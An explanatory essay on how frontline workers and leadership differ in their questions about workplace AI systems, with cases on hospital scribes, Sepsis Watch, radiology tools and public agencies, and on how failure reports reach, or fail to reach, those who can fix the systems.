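# How frontline users' questions about AI systems differ from leadership's, and what oversight misses

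## Who are the frontline users, who oversees the systems, and what path does a failure report take?

Hospitals, call centers and public agencies use AI systems to write records, rank cases and suggest what staff should say or do. The nurses, call center agents and caseworkers who use these systems all day seldom choose them, but they are often the first to see them go wrong. Whether anyone fixes a fault depends on whether their reports reach someone with the power to change the system or switch it off.

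In an invented case, a man comes to a same-day clinic in an English hospital with an infected cut on his leg. The doctor's computer is running an ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the record. The man mentions that penicillin once gave him a rash and a swollen face. The draft note covers the cut, the fever and the blood tests but leaves out the allergy. The doctor, who has four people waiting, reads the note, sees nothing wrong and approves it. That evening, a second doctor works from the note and prescribes flucloxacillin, which is a penicillin. The nurse who brings the first dose asks the man about allergies. When he tells her, she checks the note, sees that the allergy is missing and doesn't give the drug. The doctor prescribes something else, and the nurse adds the allergy to the record herself and returns to her other work.

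Such an omission is plausible. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for the health organisations that buy these tools, lists "missing critical information" among the clinical hazards. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a simulated test in which a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known".

### The people and the systems

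The nurse and both doctors are frontline users, meaning workers who use an AI system while serving patients, customers or the public, and who did not choose it. The nurse counts as a user because she relied on what the scribe wrote, even though she never operated it. Leadership means the executives, directors and managers who buy, approve or fund a system, or who can stop it. NHS England addresses its guidance to two such leaders, the chief information officer and the chief clinical information officer, and expects them to assign a clinical safety officer and set up a hazard log and a monitoring plan.

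The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The developer is the company or team that builds the model or the product around it. The system may well have two developers, because a scribe company can build its product on a language model that another firm trained.

Legal texts use different words for the same parties. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system "under its authority" (European Commission, *Article 3*). *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary of recent amendments by the law firm Orrick, describes deployers as "users". So a lawyer who writes about users' duties generally means the hospital, and the Act's 68 definitions include no term for the employee using the system.

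Oversight consists of the metrics, audits, human review, risk classification, reporting and inspection meant to detect and correct failures. For scribes, NHS England asks for continuing audits of clinical documentation, reviews of incident reports, and monitoring data that the hospital collects independently of the manufacturer. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator, may look at whether staff have had training and have a way to report problems. But the first check is done by a frontline user, who must review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. The hospital therefore depends on doctors to read the notes carefully, even though the same guidance lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as a risk to manage.

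Five other kinds of system recur in these workplaces. A risk score estimates how likely an event is, such as a patient's sudden decline or a child's removal from home. An alert interrupts the worker when a score or a rule crosses a threshold. Chat tools answer questions that staff or customers type in. A call center assistant follows a live call and shows suggested answers to the person taking it. AI agents, as distinct from the human agents who answer phones, carry out steps themselves, such as issuing a refund or moving an appointment. Some failures of these systems are easy to see. If a chat tool gives out a dead phone number, the next caller will complain. Other failures are harder to notice, because a worker who sees a risk score of 34 can't tell from the number alone that it should have been 61.

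### Work as imagined and work as done

"Review and approve" is a step in the work as someone at a desk pictures it. Safety researchers call this "work as imagined", meaning the assumptions people hold, openly or not, about how work should go. "Work as done" is how it actually goes, on one occasion or routinely. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics in the 1950s. It also uses two older labels, the "sharp end" for the people doing the work and the "blunt end" for those who plan and manage it from a distance.

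Everybody imagines their own work too, and Hollnagel sees little harm in that. A nurse whose morning plan fails knows it by ten o'clock and adjusts. Problems arise when people plan work that others will do elsewhere and later, because the planners get little feedback and their information is incomplete, late and partly out of date. Their plans also assume certain working conditions, which Hollnagel calls the world as imagined.

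In the scribe's case, the assumed conditions are that the reader has time and remembers the conversation. Review catches a wrong dose tolerably well because the dose is on the page for anyone to question. To catch an omission, a reader has to compare the note with what the patient said, which the doctor who wrote the evening prescription had not heard.

Hollnagel and Clay-Williams present the two terms as a way to compare expected with actual work, without ruling that one of them is right. Staff have bad habits as well as good ones, and Hollnagel does not claim that only they understand the work. He would neither force practice to match the plan nor rewrite the plan to match practice, since practice keeps changing. He wants organisations to treat the gap as a source of information and to keep the variation in how people work "within acceptable limits". His article, in an aviation safety magazine,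 is an argument without data, and it does not say who sets those limits. Still, his point about feedback applies to any AI system that a head office buys for a hundred sites, because the planners will not be there when it fails. One of the few ways they can find out is a failure report, which is any account by a user that an AI system did something wrong, harmful or unusable.

### Street-level bureaucrats

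Lipsky (1980), a political scientist, describes the same gap in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. The book is about public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do it, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges, and many health workers. Lipsky argues that these "street-level bureaucrats" make policy, because their individual decisions about whom to arrest, whom to admit, and whose application to treat as urgent add up to what the agency does, whatever the legislature or senior management wrote down.

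Lipsky thinks an agency can remove workers' discretion with tighter rules only up to a point. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to set procedures, and citizens want compassion for special circumstances as well as impartial treatment. Adding rules can even increase discretion, because once there are enough of them to contradict each other, workers have to choose which ones to apply.

Two of his cases show how workers use their discretion. Doctors in American veterans' hospitals got around a ban on treating outpatients by listing them as patients who needed care before an expected admission, though few were ever admitted. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, the list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months. In Boston, the housing authority adopted a rule in 1968 that applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest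 vacancy ratios, to integrate the projects racially. Staff who wanted to keep favoring elderly white applicants told them how to qualify as emergencies and retrieved their files while other applicants' files stayed lost. The doctors were probably helping their patients, while the housing staff were defeating a civil rights measure. A worker's departure from official procedure is therefore not by itself evidence that the procedure was wrong, and the same caution applies when a worker departs from an AI system's recommendation.

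*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* rightly argues that Lipsky pays too little attention to managers, who also have plenty of discretion and whose decisions shape the conditions in which frontline staff use theirs. In the invented clinic, somebody chose the scribe's note template and somebody decided how many patients to schedule in an afternoon, and both decisions contributed to the doctor's hurried approval.

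When an AI system makes a recommendation, a street-level bureaucrat such as a caseworker must also decide whether to follow or override it. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) applies Lipsky's idea to caseworkers and triage nurses who override official recommendations, and calls on designers of allocation tools to account for professional judgment instead of suppressing it. The idea fits call centers less well, because an agent at a private company often follows a script and has far less discretion than a judge or a teacher. She still decides, however, whether to read out the assistant's suggestions.

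An override deals with one output for one person. Unless somebody asks the worker for a reason, leadership learns at most that it happened.

### The eight stages of a report

In the clinic the patient is safe, but the scribe will go on drafting notes in the same way tomorrow. For the hospital to learn of the fault, a good deal more has to happen. The chemical industry offers a precedent for breaking this path into stages. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) used more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical facilities to build a seven-stage framework with which a site can look for the weak links in its own program. For an AI system, eight stages cover the ground:

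1. The failure occurs. The scribe drafts a note without the allergy.
2. Someone notices. The nurse does, because the patient answers her question. A confused patient might not have.
3. Someone attributes the problem to the AI. Attribution means recognising that an AI system contributed. The nurse is looking at a note with a doctor's name on it, and her natural guess is that the doctor forgot.
4. Someone voices it. She mentions it to the doctor, or to the nurse in charge.
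5. Someone records it, so that the account outlasts the conversation.
6. Someone labels the record so that others can find it. "Documentation error" puts it among hundreds of ordinary slips. The name and version of the scribe would set it apart.
7. The report reaches someone with authority over the system, who can change its settings, press the supplier or suspend its use.
8. A change follows, and the people who reported the problem hear about it.

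The failure the nurse caught is a near miss, meaning it was caught before it did harm. Safety bodies define the term differently. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, includes events in which early detection or luck spared the patient harm. The glossary of the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, gives an example similar to the invented one, in which a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin and does not react. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) follows international classifications that separate near misses from "no-harm incidents" and record separately whether the event reached the patient. Under those classifications, the penicillin case would probably be a no-harm incident.

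Whether anyone was harmed hardly matters for finding the fault in the scribe, since the note has the same gap either way. It matters more in law. The definition of a "serious incident" that the European Commission reproduces covers death, serious harm to health and a short list of other damage and legal breaches. The nurse's catch would ordinarily fall outside it because nobody was harmed.

Many failures go unreported because the worker has already solved her own problem. Our nurse typed in the allergy by hand, and from now on she may ask every patient about allergies before she opens the note. This is a workaround, an informal fix that lets work continue but leaves the fault in place. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes workarounds as ordinary in health care, where staff get necessary tasks done despite obstacles and do not necessarily report them. *Nurses’ workarounds in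 acute healthcare settings* notes that some people class workarounds with errors and violations, while others see them as improvisation or innovation. *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice* adds that a workaround may get past the immediate obstacle but is not effective in the long term. The nurse's new habit is good for her patients, but nobody in leadership hears about the scribe's mistake, and a colleague without the habit is as exposed as before. Workers also stay silent for other reasons, including fear and workload.

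In As'ad's framework, events enter the record through voluntary reports, audits, and daily safety huddles, where staff raise concerns aloud and a designated person writes them down. A missed attribution can therefore sometimes be corrected later, since an auditor who compares notes with recordings may connect a dozen "forgotten" allergies to the same scribe. How reports are labeled affects how easily an auditor can make that connection. As'ad's basic fields are the type of event, whether it reached the patient, how someone detected it, and the unit where it happened. He designed them for general hospital safety, and they suit that purpose, but a report with only those fields filled in would not show that an AI system was involved.

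An escalation channel is a route by which a failure report can reach someone with authority over the system, though it doesn't guarantee what happens to the report after that. A form that ends at a help desk with no say over the scribe only records the problem. NHS England points hospitals to two external routes. Safety concerns go into the local incident system, which feeds a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. If the scribe counts as a medical device, the hospital should also report concerns to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card portal.

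Losses compound along the path. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five failures make it through each of the seven steps after the first. Then only 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 percent, lead to a change that the reporter hears about, even though no single step looks bad. A director who sees five reports in a year cannot tell whether the scribe failed six times or six hundred, or at which step the other failures dropped out.

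The path is also less orderly than a numbered list suggests. A nurse who knows the clinical safety officer can telephone, so the report reaches someone with authority before anyone has recorded it. That may fix the fault quickly, but if nobody writes it down afterwards, the next hospital to buy the same scribe will find no record of it. The hospital can also correct the template without telling the nurse, which leaves her unable to tell that her call made a difference. As'ad warns that long delays between a report and a visible response can wear down frontline staff's willingness to take part.

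## How do frontline users' questions about an AI system differ from leadership's?

Leaders who receive a failure report have often been asking different questions about the system than the person who wrote it. Kellogg, Sendak and Balu describe an example from Duke University Hospital in MIT Sloan Management Review. The leaders of the intensive care unit wanted to relieve overcrowding. Research had shown that patients with one type of heart attack did not need intensive care, so the leaders asked for an AI tool that would help emergency room doctors identify these patients and send them elsewhere. Developers and cardiologists worked on it for a year. Within three weeks of the launch, the emergency doctors were objecting to entering data into a system outside their normal routine, and to outsiders who seemed to know little about how an emergency room runs. One said, "We don't need a tool to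 tell us how to do our job," and the launch failed.

Three studies found similar clashes elsewhere. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people in three American public agencies, most of them leaders or developers. For *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) spent 20 months at an airport where janitors had to look after floor-cleaning robots. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 doctors, bankers and other workers about systems they used in their daily work. The questions in the table paraphrase what people told these researchers or what those people's decisions implied.

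| Subject | A leader's question | A user's question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | Will it free up beds and reduce costs? | Why should I enter extra data so that another unit benefits? | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Accuracy | How accurate and fair is it compared with our staff? | Is it reliable on this scan, with images of this quality? | Leader: Kawakami and colleagues. User: Lee and colleagues |
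| What the system cannot see | Will the supplier explain how it calculates the scores? | Does it know that this customer went bankrupt after a natural disaster? | Leader: Kawakami and colleagues. User: Lee and colleagues |
| Adoption and workload | How do we convince staff to use it? | Who will make sure that the data going into it is right? | Kawakami and colleagues |
| Override | Did the doctor follow the recommendation? | If I choose something else, will I have to defend it? | Leader: MIT Sloan Management Review. User: Lee and colleagues |
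| Liability and blame | Could someone use its scores against us in a lawsuit? | What do I tell the customer it has just turned down? | Leader: Kawakami and colleagues. User: Lee and colleagues |
| Strategy | Will trying it early put us ahead of competitors? | Why is it running when the building is full of people? | Kang and Fox |

A leader's question usually has one answer for the whole organisation, such as a budget or an accuracy rate. Users ask their question again for each patient or customer, and an average does not answer it. Suppose a tool is right for 95 patients in 100, and all five mistakes fall among the six who have an unusual medical history. A director can correctly report 95 percent accuracy while a nurse correctly says the tool is nearly useless for those six. The Duke researchers similarly noticed that when users help choose which parts of their work to test a tool on, they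 pick the hardest parts.

### Who benefits, who does the work and who decides

Kellogg and colleagues followed 15 decision support tools at Duke Health over five years and traced staff resistance to three conflicts of interest between a tool's sponsors and its users.

Frontline users' questions concern benefits, labor and autonomy. The emergency doctors would have done the extra work for the heart attack tool, while the intensive care unit would have had more free beds. Developers need users to reconcile data from different departments, define what the tool should produce and check its results, but users have little reason to do this work for a tool that helps somebody else. Once the heart attack tool was running, senior managers and intensive care doctors could see what it had recommended for a patient and whether the emergency doctor had complied. This let people who had never examined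 the patient second-guess a decision that used to be the doctor's own.

Duke based its remedies on this diagnosis. Cardiologists wanted a tool to identify patients with low-risk blood clots in the lung, who could go home instead of taking up a bed. The developers asked emergency staff what made these discharges difficult, learned that follow-up appointments were hard to arrange, and worked on that too. Hospital leaders also changed how they measured emergency staff to give them credit for handling these patients well. For a kidney disease tool, Duke created a new clinical post. The person in it checked the tool's alerts for more than 50,000 adults and passed on only the convincing ones, which spared family doctors frequent interruptions.

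Kellogg and colleagues draw on a single health system, concentrate on tools that succeeded, and do not report how many of the 15 ran into each conflict. They also treat adoption as the goal, asking how project leaders can win users over and spending little time on whether the emergency doctors might have had a sound clinical reason to refuse. A manager who reads every objection as a conflict of interest could miss a real fault in the tool.

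### Technological frames

An older explanation is that frontline users and leaders assume different things about a technology. In the working paper *Technological Frames*, Orlikowski and Gash (1993) argue that people act on assumptions, expectations and knowledge that they rarely examine. They call the part that concerns technology a "technological frame", which covers what a system is for, when to use it and what will follow from using it.

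People who work closely together tend to share a frame, or way of understanding a system, and different groups can hold different frames of the same system. Orlikowski and Gash suggest that line managers think about strategy and financial returns, technologists see a tool for a particular task, and users look for immediate help with their daily work. Frames are "congruent" when they match on the main points, even if they differ in detail. They are incongruent when, for example, managers expect a system to transform the business while users think it is meant to speed up and control their work. Orlikowski and Gash expect incongruent frames to cause conflict and failed projects. But their own field study compared technologists with users, and they base their account of managers on theory and other researchers' cases, so that account is better read as a prediction.

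The airport robots fit the theory fairly well. Their maker gave the airport four of them in return for a place to test new versions, and designed them as co-workers that would fit into a cleaner's routine and reduce the work. The airport's marketing staff wanted to get ahead of competitors and show passengers that it was safe to travel during the pandemic. The janitors thought the robots needed an empty floor, having watched them jerk back and forth when people passed on both sides, spill water and stop. One complained that tending them added ten minutes to the job. Administrators kept the robots running during the day even as passengers returned, and many janitors concluded that this was "just for show". That was a reasonable guess, given what the marketing staff told Kang and Fox. When the researchers asked a technician from the manufacturer how to deal with malfunctions, he said the biggest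 challenge was getting people used to the equipment.

Early and detailed conversation should help if frontline users and leadership differ mainly in their assumptions, but a user whose interests differ from leadership's can understand a tool perfectly and still not want it. Nothing in the Duke account suggests that the emergency doctors had misunderstood the heart attack tool, and Duke's remedies for other tools changed who benefited and who did the work. At the airport, assumptions and interests both seem to have divided the groups, since the administrators had their own reasons for wanting the robots on show.

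### What users want to know before relying on a tool

For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides wanting the reasons behind a particular prediction, the pathologists asked about the system's known strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "subjective point-of-view". They compared this to what they know about the colleagues they ask for a second opinion. For example, a pathologist who knows that a colleague grades borderline samples severely can allow for it.

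So users ask general questions too. The pathologists wanted general facts to help them judge individual cases, and an overall accuracy figure does not supply those facts. The researchers later wrote introductory materials for an AI assistant, and Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* that the materials affected how pathologists used the assistant in a study.

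*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) presents a bank of questions that users might ask an AI system, such as why it gave one answer rather than another. Lee and colleagues still cite the paper as a foundation for designing explanations, but its questions came from the research literature and from interviews with designers, who were imagining what users would ask.

A radiologist in Lee and colleagues' own study had a more specific version of the pathologists' request. He wanted the system to warn him when a scan's slice thickness or angle, or a mismatch with the training data, might make it worse at finding a bleed. He also complained that the tool showed users the same thing regardless of their expertise. Experts in the study wanted a quick signal to check their own judgment against, while less experienced doctors needed the reasoning explained.

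### What leaders think worries their staff

Kawakami and colleagues set out to study the people with power over AI systems in social services and other public agencies. They identified 19 American state, city and county agencies that had used or considered such tools, and three agreed to take part. Contacts at those agencies decided whom the researchers could meet. The participants were six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two frontline leaders and two frontline workers. In each 90-minute session, the researchers interviewed participants and asked them to list what an agency should consider before adopting a tool.

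Most of the leaders and developers favored more use of AI and described repeated efforts to "convince" frontline staff. They attributed the staff's doubts to poor technical knowledge or fear of losing their jobs. One leader said it was difficult to persuade "non-data people". A developer said workers still feared being replaced, however often the agency told them the tool would only inform their decisions, and blamed popular media for making algorithms seem mysterious. Another hoped to build trust by applying the same accuracy and fairness measures to human decisions, so that staff would see they were already following a kind of algorithm.

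The frontline workers raised different concerns. One, who had helped pilot a tool, had heard people say that all it took was to "push a button". The worker replied that the tool would be only as good as its data, that somebody had to check that staff entered the data consistently, and that each small extra task was one more of a thousand cuts. This worker thought people who called it easy did not understand the job. Another, who had tested a tool meant to help decide whether children in care could go home, expected lawyers to quote a reassuring score in court even when caseworkers knew of violence or drug use in the home.

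The frontline participants also wanted to be involved before a pilot, while they could still influence what the model should predict and whether staff could use their own discretion. One worker said that colleagues took part in the pilot without really assessing the output. Perhaps they were afraid of insulting the developers, short of time, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. An agency would have been wrong to take their silence as approval of the tool.

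Only one agency put frontline staff forward, and its two workers were selected through its managers' contact with the researchers. Their answers cannot show what most caseworkers worry about, or that the leaders were wrong about other staff, many of whom may well fear for their jobs. The study supports the narrower conclusion that the leaders' explanation left out concerns that people who had tried the tools thought serious.

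Other people's accounts lend some support to those concerns. A developer at a different agency recalled a researcher warning that a new tool would create extra data entry. Filling in the fields automatically would have avoided this, but the team did not control the system that held the data. At the airport, Kang and Fox held workshops with 16 janitors, who complained about extra work and wanted training. The senior shift manager with the most robot training circled five of the 14 tasks on the administrators' maintenance checklist because nobody had taught him how to do them.

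### How the questions change with experience and with the tool

Worry about jobs and skills grew among employees at North Carolina's transportation department as they used an AI tool. If fear for jobs were only a misunderstanding, as the leaders in Kawakami and colleagues' study treated it, it should fade as people get to know a tool. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) surveyed 124 of the department's employees before and after eight weeks with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. The share who worried about jobs and skills rose from about 18 percent to 44 percent, while worry about accuracy fell from about 74 percent to 44 percent and worry about privacy fell from about 56 percent to 23 percent. Shoghli and colleagues interpret the jobs and skills category broadly,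 to include over-reliance and the loss of critical thinking, so the increase does not mean that so many people expected to lose their jobs.

Ratings of the tool's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, while trust hardly changed. Individual views changed more than these averages show. Shoghli and colleagues grouped staff by their initial attitudes and found that 14 of the 35 "skeptics" became more positive, while 13 of the 19 "champions" became less so. They suggest that experience corrected expectations in both directions. That is plausible, but people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give milder ones in the next anyway, and the study had no comparison group. One of the three authors also works for the department. The participants were office employees who used Copilot mainly for low-risk tasks, with training and under rules that required human review, so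 the findings may not apply to a nurse responding to an alarm.

Users' questions also depend on how much the system decides. Lee and colleagues divide the tools in their interviews into three roles. One is the "assistant", which offers suggestions. The diagnostic tools played this role for the six doctors, who made the final decision themselves and mostly wanted to know when the tool might be wrong.

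An "arbiter" makes the decision and leaves a person to explain it. The five bank employees worked with one that approved or refused loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. She wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. A colleague had seen two friends in very similar situations apply and only one succeed, and he had no idea what to tell them. Others knew of bankruptcies that followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster, but the system gave them few ways to add that context.

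The "manager" role covers systems whose output becomes the expected course of action, such as automatic shift schedulers. A crew member at a multinational chain wanted to know why the same colleague was always working at the bar. He was asking about a pattern over time, so an explanation of one day's schedule would not have helped him. In recruiting, the system's recommendation was the usual starting point, and a director said that anyone who disagreed with it had to explain themselves to the team.

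Lee and colleagues call the bankers' predicament "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that the worker answers for an outcome the system decided. The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Nearly every role in the study is in one industry, so the bankers' questions may reflect banking as much as the system's authority, and the researchers interviewed nobody from the organisations' leadership about deployment decisions. The team described the second half of the same sessions in 2024, so the interviews also predate the AI agents that companies deploy in 2026. Still, a call center worker who has to explain why an AI agent refused a refund would be in much the same position.

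### What happens when surveys ask both groups

A December 2026 survey by UKG, which sells software for managing staff, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence found that executives and frontline employees disagreed about how AI affected frontline jobs. *Executives say AI is helping frontline workers. The workers disagree* (Dunham, 2026) reports that 91 percent of executives at companies using AI for frontline work believed it was making employees' jobs easier. But 65 percent of frontline employees said AI had made their job harder, according to *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI* (Blake, 2026).

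The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 1,770 executives came from the United States, Britain and Australia, while the roughly 7,400 workers came from ten countries. Executives were also guessing at other people's experience, while workers described their own. UKG defines frontline employees broadly. *More Perspectives from the Frontline Workforce* (2025), the report on its previous survey, includes people who manufacture products as well as those who deal with customers. UKG also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its vice president of products told Dunham that employers should redesign work around AI instead of adding AI to existing processes, and a software company can profit from that advice.

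Fifty-nine percent of the workers said their company had never asked how AI was affecting them. In the same survey, 91 percent of executives believed that their AI tools were clearly communicated and understood. If the workers are right, many of those executives had not collected the information they would need to know whether that was true.

Workers look happier in other surveys. *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* (Davison, 2026) reports that in UKG's previous survey, of 8,200 frontline employees, those who used AI were less likely to say they were burned out. In the December survey, 49 percent of frontline workers who used AI said that it had increased their workload and contributed to their burnout. These results could both be true, because the earlier survey compared users with non-users, who may have had harder jobs to begin with, while the December survey recorded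 what users blamed for their burnout. BCG (2026), a consultancy that sells AI services, found that 42 percent of frontline employees who regularly used AI said it saved them a full workday or more each week, but also that many people reported a heavier mental load.

### Disagreements within each group

Some users are keener on AI than their managers. UKG's *Gen Z Employees Embrace AI at Work*, a press release from June 2025, described young American employees as more enthusiastic about AI than older colleagues, and nearly half of the young employees said their bosses didn't understand it. Workers who complain about a tool may simply want a better one. In the December 2026 survey, 73 percent of the youngest frontline workers said AI had made their job harder, yet 79 percent still wanted to use it if it solved real problems at work.

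Users can also disagree about whether to follow a system. One supply chain analyst, himself a user, sounded like a manager when he told Lee and colleagues that he was frustrated with people who ignored the system's output, because one person's departure from the plan "breaks everything for everyone else".

Leaders disagree as well, and some ask about much more than cost. In a city agency that Kawakami and colleagues studied, a council member noticed that an AI tool for assessing roads was directing investment toward wealthy neighborhoods. The agency asked the supplier to explain, but the supplier refused, saying the information was proprietary. A researcher inside an agency, interviewed for the same study, said colleagues were tired of the complaint that their tools served the agency's goals rather than the public's. Some participants wanted lawyers involved early, while one leader avoided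 lawyers because they considered only the risks.

The same leader described a risk score for child welfare screening that never went into use. A director with the power to stop it did so after asking what the score would have meant for her own family. She had been a teenage parent from a minority group, her family had come to the attention of child services, and she doubted that the algorithm would have helped her. The leader thought she was mistaken and that the algorithm would have rated her family as very low risk.

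## What have studies in hospitals found?

Researchers have spent months in hospitals watching frontline users work with AI systems, and have seen things that a survey would miss. Three of the studies below, based on fieldwork finished by 2020, cover a risk score for sepsis, tools that read scans and X-rays, and a system that screens photographs of the eye. These tools are older than the ones hospitals now buy. They gave a score or marked an image without explanation, whereas a current language model can write out reasons, good or bad. The newer cases, from 2023 onwards, involve a wearable monitor, a hospital chatbot and ambient scribes.

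### How nurses turned a risk score into care

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down organs. Early treatment helps, but doctors easily mistake the symptoms for something else. Duke University Hospital, part of the health system where Kellogg and colleagues followed 15 tools, began using Sepsis Watch in November 2018. Every hour, the tool's model estimates how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within four hours. An app shows each patient on a card, colored from yellow for low risk to red for high risk, or black if the patient already meets the hospital's definition of sepsis. *Sepsis Watch*, a project manager's account from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, describes the aim as a "minimally burdensome workflow" for frontline staff.

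*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) studied the system over two years. An earlier paper (Elish, 2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reported interviews with eight nurses and seven emergency doctors, which began four months after the launch.

Under the official procedure, a nurse from the rapid response team watched the app from another part of the hospital. When a red or black card appeared, she reviewed the patient's chart and phoned the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse made sure that staff ordered and completed the standard tests and treatments.

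A red card came with no explanation, so nurses looked for one in the lab results, the medications, the patient's history and the notes that emergency staff were writing. If the chart was nearly empty, they often waited until they had enough information to feel confident calling. They grouped several patients from the same part of the department into one call and avoided ringing just before a shift change. Some began by asking if it was a good time, and others mentioned a detail from the chart, such as a cough or a test already ordered, to show that they had read it.

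When a doctor asked why a patient was at high risk, the nurse could not explain. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article in WIRED. If the doctor disagreed, the discussion usually ended. One nurse told Sandhu that she didn't try to argue, because the doctor knew the patient and she was looking at a computer screen.

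Nurses do not normally phone senior doctors to suggest a diagnosis. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Hao reports that one nurse recalled thinking "Are you kidding me?" when she heard the plan for them to do so. Head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over. Some doctors at first saw the calls as a legal threat, worrying that a patient they chose not to treat might later sue them. Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts "repair work", meaning mending routines and relationships that a new system has disrupted. They argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work.

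Some of the repairs had drawbacks. The model can identify likely cases within an hour of a patient's arrival, and a nurse who waits for more results loses part of that head start. Hao reports that the nurses decided to call only once a day, about several patients at a time. The nurses in Sandhu's interviews describe grouping their calls but mention no such limit, and one call a day would make little sense for a score that predicts four hours ahead.

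Leadership and the emergency doctors disagreed about whether Duke had a sepsis problem. Managers had the hospital's statistics and treated sepsis as a priority, while some doctors, busy with broken bones and psychiatric crises, found the system a nuisance. But one doctor told Sandhu that emergency staff thought about sepsis all the time and so didn't need the help. One complaint was that a call reliably came about an hour after a doctor ordered blood cultures, so the model seemed to be repeating the doctor's own suspicion. A doctor also remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call. The nurses were more positive, but the implementation team had given them data on the program's success, and several doctors were still asking for similar feedback.

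The complaints reached people who could act on them because the Sepsis Watch team ran the interviews. The team stopped requiring a call when a doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, and it gave nurses more space for comments in the app. Sandhu lists no changes to the model itself, although the missed patients were arguably the most serious complaint. Several of the study's authors are named inventors of the model, and four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop the program, so the findings may be a little too favorable.

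Hospital managers said that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. According to Royer's (2020) summary of their report, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the score or from the nurses, whose calls kept sepsis in the doctors' minds. Duke introduced the score and the calls together, so better results alone could not show which was responsible. The answer matters to any hospital that might buy such a model without paying for the nurses.

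Bailey (2020) studied an algorithm for acute kidney injury at two English hospitals and found that coordinating work around the algorithm could draw attention away from patient care.

### Why most radiologists set AI results aside

Radiologists whose AI tool marks a scan without giving a reason are in much the same position as Duke's nurses. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months and more than 500 hours in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. They observed 40 radiologists who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, lung cancer and delayed bone growth in children. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output. All three tools had strong published results, but in most of the cases the researchers observed, the output differed from the radiologist's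 opinion.

Breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The tool typically marked extra spots that they had already judged normal, so they gave these a quick second look and moved on. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. The absence of a mark was no more useful to them. If a radiologist was worried about a spot, she could not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

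The bone specialists had looked forward to their tool because matching a child's hand X-ray to a book of standard images seemed an ideal job for a computer. But the book goes up in one-year steps, and the tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. Nobody could tell which bones it had relied on. When a radiologist disagreed with it, she could only look again at the same X-ray and book, and she rarely changed her mind.

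Only the lung specialists regularly used the tool's results. They checked each mark by zooming in, scrolling through the neighboring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and comparing older scans, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". In one case, the tool marked three possible nodules that the radiologist had not flagged, and after checking he accepted two and rejected the third. When the tool went down one afternoon, another radiologist messaged the technician, phoned, and put the case aside while she waited.

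The researchers found similar attitudes to AI in all three departments, so the lung group was not simply more open-minded. A lung scan contains hundreds of spots that might be nodules, and radiologists knew that they missed some, so a second opinion was useful. The scan also gave them plenty of material to check that opinion against. The bone specialists had only a single X-ray to check against, and the breast specialists had too little time to check.

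Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether ignoring the tools hurt anyone, because they lacked patients' long-term results. But they do show how easily leadership could have missed that radiologists were ignoring them. The radiologists routinely opened the AI results, so a manager counting clicks would have seen full adoption in all three departments. A leader of AI research at the hospital thought explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. The researchers don't describe the radiologists' frustration ever reaching this person. The study also found that the method behind the bone tool could map the areas that mattered most to a result, but Urbanside had not put this feature into use.

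Newer tools that provide explanations for their results should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Someone has to read and check the explanation, and a breast radiologist with three minutes per patient would have little time to do either.

### Alerts that nurses had to answer

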